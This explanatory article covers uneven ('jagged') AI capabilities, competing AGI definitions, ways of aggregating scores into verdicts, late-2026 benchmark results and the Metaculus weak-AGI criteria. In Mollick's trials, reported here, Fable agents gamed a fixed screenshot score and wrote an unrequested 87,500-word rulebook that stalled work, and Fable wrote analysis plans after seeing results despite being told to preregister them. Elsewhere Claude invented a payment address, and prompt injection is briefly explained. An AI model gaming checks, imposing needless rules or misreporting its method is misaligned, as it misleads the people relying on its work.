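# Uneven AI capabilities and AGI definitions that require human parity on every task, as triggers for action

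## Uneven abilities, AGI definitions and action triggers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Definitions differ on how broad the range must be and which humans to compare against. The term matters outside research because forecasters bet on AGI's arrival and companies have written it into charters and contracts. AI systems improve unevenly, which complicates all of these uses. A single system can outperform specialists at some kinds of work and still fail at things most adults can do, so it can meet one part of a definition and not the rest.

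### Jaggedness

The usual word for this unevenness is *jaggedness*, which goes back to an experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) worked with the Boston Consulting Group to give 758 of its consultants realistic tasks. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best language model), or with GPT-4 and a short training in using it.

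About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. On average, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and earned better grades. The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers designed this assignment to be about as complex as the first, but such that GPT-4 would get it wrong without human guidance. According to the 2026 journal version, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. The AI-assisted answers still scored higher for coherence. The researchers described a "jagged frontier" between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms, and a worker cannot tell which side a task is on from how difficult it looks.

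Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, has since spread the image. NAB Amplify quotes his comparison with an invisible wall. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words look equally hard, but they stood on different sides of it. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", meaning that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but also fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026) records in *Phrase*, a note on the history of the expression, that Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy granted he might have come across it. Karpathy's meaning, now the common one, was slightly different, because he was describing the model by itself, whereas the consultants' experiment measured people working with AI.

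Because people are uneven too, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness against a human baseline. Jaggedness is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. A system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, and so does one that is better than people by the same margin at everything. Measuring jaggedness requires a *capability profile*, a list of a system's scores on separate skills before anyone combines them into one verdict. In the paper's small worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.0 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.0 below the human average on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.3 above the expert average and 0.5 above the human average on the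 same tasks. The example covers only two tasks, but it shows a weakness relative to people disappearing within one generation of models.

### Where definitions of AGI differ

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term AGI caught on among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed around the turn of the century to single feats, such as IBM's Deep Blue winning at chess. They wanted to return to building broadly capable machines, a goal that is hard to define.

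Definitions of AGI differ in how many tasks a system must master. *All-tasks definitions* are met only when a system reaches the human standard on every task in a stated set. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives the version most common in popular discussion, which requires a system to perform any intellectual task that a human can, at the level of a competent human. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* recounts looser definitions: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton requires "nearly all" cognitive tasks, OpenAI "most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels a "wide range" of non-physical tasks, without a number. Some researchers would rather not draw a single line. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for five steps of generality, from one specialty to the full range of human cognitive tasks. Definitions also differ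 in whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort the prominent definitions.

Ideas of general machine intelligence used to include physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) reserves these tasks for a separate idea, "Replacement AI", which makes human labor economically obsolete. *Physical AI* (2026) puts them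 back in under the name "Physical AGI". The choice matters a lot while robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

The line between cognitive and physical work is also blurry. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of a senior chemist who could in principle advise a colleague on an experiment over a video call. The advice counts as a "cognitive" task by the usual test because it can be given remotely, but it draws on decades of handling equipment.

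A definition of AGI that requires human parity also has to specify which humans. A randomly chosen adult is a low standard for tax law but a reasonable one for finding the way to a bus stop. Todd points out that employers hire people who specialize in the job, so skilled workers are a more useful comparison. No human would meet a standard set by the best person at each task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that human performance isn't a fixed standard at all, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools.

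Definitions also tend to leave open whether one system must do everything. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) explores combining models so that the strengths of one cover the gaps of another. Whether such a combination counts as one general system or several specialized ones is partly a matter of taste, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* reports the objection that an ensemble of narrow abilities is not obviously general intelligence. A milder version of the problem arises with a single model, because its test results can depend on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and context.

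The last of these choices, and perhaps the easiest to overlook, is how reliable a system must be to count as able to do a task. A system that gets a task right nine times in ten can do it in one sense, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) warns that such an average conceals pockets of high error, because a model may answer one question correctly and a near copy of it wrongly. Failures also accumulate when tasks form a chain. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, treats success over a sequence as the product of the success rates at each step. With ten steps at 95% each, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time.

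### Action triggers and partial crossings

A vague definition of AGI does little harm when the term only names a research goal, but it causes problems when something has to happen on the day the goal is reached. An *action trigger* is a condition set in advance for taking a stated action. Examples include the river level at which a town orders an evacuation and a clause that changes the terms of a contract when one party achieves AGI. Another is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability in one dangerous domain, such as cyberattacks, at which an AI developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. To apply a trigger to an AI system, someone has to decide on a given date whether the system meets the condition.

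That answer is hard to give for jagged systems. A *partial crossing* is a state in which a system meets some but not all of the conditions of a definition or threshold, or in which nobody can rule out that it meets them all. Mollick described something close to the first case in April 2025 (reproduced in Willison 2025). He did not know whether that month's leading models were AGI, and settled on calling them "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that human experts often had to find out where they could be trusted.

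### From a profile to a verdict

To answer yes or no, the judge needs a rule for combining many scores into one, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores. For example, if human level is 1 for every skill, a hypothetical system might score 4 in mathematics, 3 in coding, 1.5 in persuasion, 0.4 in month-long projects, and 0.1 in physical work.

| Rule | Result | Verdict on the invented system |
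|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | Far below human level |
| Mean | 1.8 | Well above human level |
| Mean, each score capped at 1 | 0.7 | Seven tenths of the way there |
| Share of skills at human level | 60% | Passes if the rule asks for half, fails if it asks for all |
| Maximum | 4 | Far above human level |

The minimum is the purest *weakest-link rule*, a way of combining scores in which the lowest one determines the result. Here the result is 0.1, the score for physical work. It would be the same if the system scored 0.1 at everything, or if it scored 40 in mathematics and still 0.1 in physical work. Morris and colleagues use a related idea when they base the level of AGI on the "floor" of general capability, though they want the spikes above the floor reported beside it. Coey points out that by the time a very jagged system's worst score matches humans, its other scores are far beyond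 them. If all five scores of the invented system grew in proportion, the minimum would reach 1 when mathematics stood at 40 and coding at 30.

With the plain mean, a surplus in one skill offsets a shortfall in another. The invented system would still average 1.7 if it could do no physical work and no long projects. Capping each score at 1 prevents this, but it also gives a mathematical ability four times the human level the same score as a human-level one, so the capped mean can't be used to detect a spike. The capped mean also reaches 1 only when every skill does, so requiring a score of 1 amounts to a weakest-link rule.

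The share of skills at human level is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how far each skill is from that level. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 both count as failures, as would 0.99. The share also depends on how skills are divided. Splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry, both above human level, raises it from 60% to 67% with no change in the system. The maximum reflects only the best skill, so a pocket calculator would count as superhuman because of its arithmetic. Unlike all of these measures, a capability threshold depends only on the score for one particular skill, such as coding.

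Some measures fall between the mean and the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of averages set by an exponent *p*. Each score is raised to the power *p*, the results are averaged, and the *p*-th root is taken. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the five scores and take the fifth root), at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the minimum. For the invented system these settings give 1.8, 0.94, 0.36 and 0.1. The result drops from above human level to below it at some *p* between 1 and 0, and the data don't determine which *p* to use.

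Fourati applied the same settings to published scores for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and got 58% of human level with the ordinary mean, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, so the 16% partly depends on the number he chose. He favors averaging over a range of settings. *A Definition of AGI*, the source of the GPT-5 scores, makes the simpler recommendation of publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

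### Why "every task" comes late

A definition that requires parity on every task can also be unlikely to be met by a given year, even if each condition is very likely to be met by then. Suppose it lists 20 conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met by that year. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all 20 are met by then is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

The length of the delay depends on how quickly the remaining conditions are met. Suppose the chance that any one condition is unmet halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The chance that all 20 are met then rises from 12% to 36% after one year and 60% after two, and takes more than four years to reach the 90% at which each condition started. Small changes in the definition's wording can change these figures a lot. If it required any 18 of the 20 conditions, the chance of meeting it at the start would be 68% instead of 12%.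 On average, 18 conditions are met at that point, so an all-tasks definition would normally be only partly met.

The assumption that the conditions are independent is probably wrong. If one advance, such as a better way for models to remember what they learn, would satisfy several conditions, those conditions tend to be met or missed together. Suppose the 20 conditions fall into four groups of five, and each group has a 90% chance of being met all at once and is otherwise missed entirely. The chance of meeting all 20 is then 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66%. If all 20 were met or missed together, it would be 90%. Correlation can also be negative. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system which concentrates its capacity on fewer tasks gains more on them. Where progress on one condition reduces progress on another, the chance of meeting all 20 can drop below the 12% for independent conditions.

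Human experience suggests that skills are strongly correlated, since people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, although they dispute its cause. It lets an employer infer a good deal from a few exam results. Such inferences work poorly for AI, where one skill does not predict similar skills in this way, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes. But that describes a system's abilities at a given moment, while the arithmetic above depends on whether the missing skills arrive together. A very jagged system's weaknesses could all have one cause, in which case they may disappear at about the same time. If each weakness has its own cause, the figure stays closer to 12%.

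## What AI systems did well and badly in late 2026, and why

In late 2026 the best AI systems were strongest in mathematics and programming. They did worse at work that must be right every time, at running a business, and at many physical tasks. They also had weaknesses in taste and judgment, which are harder to measure.

### Mathematics and software

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath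 problems. Those errors explain little of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model that solved 5% of the tier would have solved only about 9% of the solvable problems.

In software, AI took 11 days to port the 535,496-line codebase of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. MirrorCode, a test from Epoch and the evaluation nonprofit METR, measures whether the software AI writes works, which a line count doesn't. The AI has to rebuild a program by running the original and observing its output, without seeing its source code. According to Clark, in *Import AI 466*, AI reproduced 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one attempt each, and the best attempts at four more scored above 99%. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a task that Epoch and METR estimate would take a person between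 2 and 17 weeks. These results count the best of several attempts, so they don't show how often models succeed.

### Long tasks

A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length:

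p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours when METR evaluated it in the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a similar gap, at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Mythos Preview would meet a definition of AGI that required eight-hour tasks at 50% success, but not at 80%. If the curve ran through exactly 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, it would give about 68 minutes at 90% and less than 4 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99%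 horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore not have fixed many of its failures.

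METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and a suite with few very long tasks has too few of these. METR then has to extrapolate beyond its data.

Shorter horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An action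 trigger set at a particular number of hours would depend on the horizon, which is less certain than the doubling time.

After reanalyzing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) concluded in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases in task length.

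METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They come with full instructions and an automatic check of the result, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizon for real work inside those companies is much shorter than METR's chart implies. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

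METR responded to part of this problem in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

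### Operating a computer and running a shop

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. Its strict score counts only fully completed tasks, while its partial score also gives credit for the parts of a task done correctly. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89 on the partial measure and 55 on the strict one on version 2.1. If both scores are averages over the same tasks, the model earned about three quarters of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish. Failures that accumulate over a series of steps can produce a gap of this size. For example, a model that has an 89% chance of completing each of five independent parts will complete the whole task about 56% of the time. Someone who wants a finished expense report will care about the strict score, but the partial score better indicates how close the model is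 to finishing more of them.

In Project Vend, an experiment Toner recounts, Anthropic had Claude run a shop consisting of a small fridge and a payment terminal. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with the employees who were its customers. It made sales, but when offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said only that it would think about it. It also gave some customers a payment address it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

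Newer models still struggle with parts of running a business. Fable 5.2 did poorly in November 2026 on Vending-Bench, a simulated year of running a vending business, according to Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark and was quoted by thezvi. The model placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its goods and had trouble with memory. It also treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps set by the testers. Several commentators replied that it was right, since this was a test. The result therefore reflects both weak bargaining and suspicion that the model might not show in a real shop.

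### Physical work

Anthropic has twice tested how well Claude can control a four-legged robot, according to Clark, one of the company's founders. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks alone. People with its help were about twice as effective as people without it, and took 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. It hit a ball but could not move it back to its starting position, which people had also found hard. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve robotics and attributes the gains to the general scaling of its models.

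Household robots have improved on some chores. The startup Sunday reports that its robots folded laundry successfully in 99.1% of attempts, with 778 successes across nine types of garment, which implies about seven failures. Sunday also says that the reliability it gained by training on its own robots carried over to homes the robots had not seen. The 12% overall success rate on household tasks in Stanford's AI Index covers much more than folding clothes. Sunday's result shows that a robot can become reliable at one chore in unfamiliar surroundings, but not that it can take up an unfamiliar chore. Both Sunday and Anthropic were testing their own products.

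Fable 5.2 extended the progress to simulated robots. Anthropic says the model beat other general models and most robot-specific systems on RoboDojo, which tests control of a two-armed robot from camera images. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that engineers built and tested the devices, one of them a USB speaker, and that the model had no connection to the instruments or machines. The prototypes had not gone through full electrical validation, heat testing or commercial certification.

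### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who had called the leading models of April 2025 "Jagged AGI", used Fable 5.2 before its release on November 9, 2026. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he gives a working definition of AGI as an AI that matches most human experts on most of the intellectual work people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He tested the model in several fields to see how general it was.

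Fable first made a short film entirely in code from a single request, and Mollick considered the result comparable to a human expert's work. He then asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, though he knew of no public instructions for doing so. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

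Fable screened 22 ideas for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. It chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before local governments ask for bids, and it read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced such a plan. He did not launch the service because he worried that it would give customers poor value for their money. The trial therefore tested whether Fable could plan a business and build a demonstration, but not whether it could run the business.

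Fable had problems with taste when Mollick asked it to make a fun version of a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, with 15 weeks of pages and tests. The second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It corrected each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them on its own.

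The same thing happened when Fable wrote a research paper. It found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that the extra companies were of low quality. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he expects from second-year doctoral students. But nobody had fully checked the findings, and Fable had written some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results, although Mollick had asked it to register them in advance. The paper was also 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.

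The clearest failure came in the largest trial. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how teams of Fable agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Quality varied, and three teams had separately made a cyclone of circling animals. Mollick, a Wharton professor, told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They decided that each new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, judged by other AI agents. Teams soon repaired only what those screenshots showed, so the lead agent banned the practice and wrote more rules. Within 12 days, a manual nobody had requested had grown to 204 sections and 87,500 words, and approving a new world took about a day. Mollick then had Fable set up a separate team of agents as consultants, and output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day.

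Mollick concedes that his vague instruction started this, and that human organizations produce bureaucracy too. But he found that no agent considered whether the work as a whole had become too long, repetitive or dull. The reviewing agents all looked for faults and added fixes, so he had to ask the larger questions himself.

He concluded that Fable is "almost" AGI. His definition covers "most" tasks, so a system could fail at a few and still meet it. Fable doesn't clearly meet it because its weaknesses occur within many of the tasks, including ones where the rest of its work is expert. In 2025 the main difficulty was unreliability, but he writes that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. This is one experienced user's judgment from a handful of projects, mostly without a human comparison group. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration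 convincing but could not afford to test the model on the same work.

### Why the profile is uneven

Toner proposes four causes of jaggedness. One is whether developers can check success automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers can check a mathematical answer or a computer program immediately, so they can repeat this process at very large scale. A business strategy may take years to show results, and even then luck may explain them. Toner's more everyday example is planning a summer of camps for several children, which is not intellectually demanding but has no obvious score to train on.

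Much of the evidence fits this account. FrontierMath and MirrorCode both have checkable answers, whereas METR's staff had to judge the AI-designed tests by hand. In Mollick's project, the agents replaced the request to polish with a score they could compute, then tried to improve it. Benchmark results fit the account less well. Anthropic's everyday model, Opus 5.5, stayed ahead of Fable 5.2 on two tests in which a judge grades finished work, but it also stayed ahead on ProgramBench, a programming test.

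Toner's next cause is whether a task's context fits into text. A codebase is already text, so a model can read all of it. Her contrasting example is a colleague who manages finances at a university. The colleague works with several awkward online systems and partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to call for an exception. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads and relationships. An AI system built for this job at one university would probably need rebuilding for the next. METR's method largely removes this difficulty because it gives people and models the same self-contained instructions. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and that an experienced employee might need less time. Models could therefore score highly on such tasks and still have the shorter horizons on real work that Naam describes.

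AI performance also depends on whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. When a scientist uses AI for research, everyone in the laboratory wants it to succeed. But an agent that reads the open web may encounter pages with hidden instructions written to hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. Military users face enemies with strong reasons to look for such weaknesses. The average success rate among cooperative users is a poor guide in these settings, because an attacker can search for one input that makes the system fail and use it repeatedly. Bargaining is a milder form of the same problem, since a supplier gains when the shopkeeper overpays.

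Toner's last cause is physical work, including the physical side of tasks that seem mental, such as the senior chemist's advice. Robots can already mix powders or liquids and measure the result, so AI can direct some materials research from start to finish. Other laboratories need more manual work, because researchers build a part, find that it doesn't fit, and build another. The robot-dog results suggest that general improvements in a model help with physical control, but Toner's examples also depend on long hands-on experience.

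Another cause of this unevenness is that mistakes do more harm in some tasks than in others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI research assistants had become more useful than AI shopping agents. A model with the same error rate in both jobs would be useful for research but a nuisance for shopping, because a user can discard a bad paragraph in a report, while a wrong purchase costs money.

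### Whether the gaps will close

People who expect the gaps to close can point to some that closed quickly. Within nine months, Claude went from failing every robot-dog task to completing nearly all of them, without a special effort by Anthropic. If skills transfer in this way, developers don't need a separate training method for each weakness. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, raises the possibility that models trained on games, code and simulations will learn how to learn, and then pick up messier work from few examples. Some people also expect AI to automate AI research and so fix its own weaknesses.

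Progress may also come in jumps. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (2025) borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. If a model can do every step of a job except one, fixing that step makes the whole job possible. A long record of AI failing at many jobs would then be weak evidence that it will keep failing at them.

The argument that these gaps will last starts with how models learn. Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that language models generalize poorly because training makes them passive predictors of text, while people explore the world and care about the results. She cites an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. She also quotes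 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

Mitchell doubts that high scores disprove this, because a model may have seen test questions during training or may reach right answers for the wrong reasons. In a 2018 study, a system for detecting skin cancer had partly learned to detect rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant growths. Her examples come from older systems, and Mollick's trials show that current ones make fewer elementary mistakes. His keyboard and literature projects support only part of her argument. Fable handled an unfamiliar device on the first try, which counts against poor generalization. But it failed to recognize when its own work was dull, and Mitchell lists poor awareness of when to be confident among the persistent faults.

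Narayanan gives a more practical reason for delay. He expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases mainly by doing real tasks inside organizations. Data from such work arrives slowly, and few people want to be affected by the system's mistakes. He also expects jobs to change as AI takes over parts of them, with workers concentrating on what it still can't do. The standard for human-level work would then keep rising, and a company run by AI would have to compete with people who also use AI.

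METR's measurements suggest that both sides could be partly right. METR found roughly similar exponential growth in several fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If horizons doubled every four months in every field, a field that started 100 times behind would reach the leader's present level in about 27 months, but the leader would still be 100 times ahead. Every field would eventually pass any fixed human standard, while capabilities remained just as uneven. If the lagging field doubled only once a year, it would take more than six and a half years to reach the leader's present level, and the gap would widen.

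Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but she objects to assuming that the path there doesn't matter. The order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and what people build next.

The main disagreement is over how well training in fields where results are easy to check carries over to other fields. Narayanan says that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would be strong evidence against his speed limit. Anthropic's robotics results may be early evidence of such transfer, but outsiders can't easily tell because, as Cotra observes, a proper test requires knowing what a model was trained on, and the companies don't publish that.

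## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. It combines their answers into a community forecast, whose median is the date by which forecasters as a group give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Each question has *resolution criteria*, the written conditions under which Metaculus declares it answered. Two long-running questions are about general AI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests, so each uses an all-tasks definition with a very short list of tasks.

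The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on January 18, 2020. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, chose tests that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading;
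- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the exam pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

An early version of the Metaculus question had a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Even then, Aguirre wrote that his tests arguably set a somewhat lower bar than a separate question about human-machine parity.

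By early 2026 some observers thought that only the game criterion was still unmet. Mollick posted in February that leading models had already met several of the criteria, according to Blockchain.News. He raised the subject again in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarizes the claim that GPT-4.5 had met the criterion for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT. All three attributions are open to dispute.

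### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes its finals, which had four judges, four programs and four human participants. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal.

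With only four judges, luck strongly affects the result. If the judges could not tell a program from a person, each would guess wrong half the time. The program would fool at least two of them in 11 out of 16 contests, or 69%, and would do so in three contests in a row only about a third of the time. So it is hard to say what passing "reliably" means.

The Loebner Prize contest no longer exists. Its organizers last held it in 2019, without judges. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous" in October 2021. The end of the contest did not invalidate the question on weakly general AI, because that question requires only a test of the same type. Metaculus administrators have said they take this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges at past contests had asked Winograd questions.

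The evidence for GPT-4.5 falls short of that reading. The claim probably rests on a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at once. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. At that rate, it would fool at least two of four Loebner judges in 94% of contests. But these participants were students and online workers, and they had a fifth of the time Loebner judges had. A judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it, which is why *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* rates this the hardest of the four criteria.

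A system can also fail this test by being too capable. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that most people could not give the exact population of Norway, so an exact answer reveals that the speaker is a program. To pass, a model that far exceeds people at facts and arithmetic has to answer less well than it can. Instructions or extra training would probably fix this easily, as the humanlike persona in the 2025 experiment suggests.

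This criterion probably remains open because nobody has given current models the required test and researchers have little reason to revive the contest, not because the models have failed. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) had already argued, after the contest's first year, that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

### Winograd sentences and SAT mathematics

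A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers interpret by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The resolution criteria name Winogrande, a larger and harder collection of such sentences, as one acceptable version of the test.

GPT-3 seems to be the wrong model to credit. In OpenAI's 2020 results, it scored just under 90% on the original Winograd sentences and at most 77.7% on Winogrande. OpenAI reported 87.5% on Winogrande for GPT-4 in 2023, which is still below the threshold. Models have improved so much since then that a current one would very likely pass, but the claim should name that model and its score.

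GPT-4 has a stronger case on the SAT. The question gives 600 points as the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800. Doubts remain about the test conditions, because OpenAI supplied images for the questions that needed them, whereas Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the exam pages alone. The early version of the question also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although some later quotations of the criteria omit this clause.

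If the limit still applies, outsiders can't check it, because AI companies don't publish their training data. SAT practice exams are easy to find online, so a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten. Such a model could score a perfect 800 and still not qualify. The limit is a sensible way to measure reasoning instead of memory, but it turns a criterion about ability into one about how developers built the system.

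Andy Matuschak, who studies tools for thinking, wrote in his notes that a specially tuned GPT-4 could probably meet all the criteria except playing Montezuma's Revenge. He called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought it was much too slow to play the game in real time, at least through OpenAI's public interface.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because points are rare, so most attempts give them no feedback.

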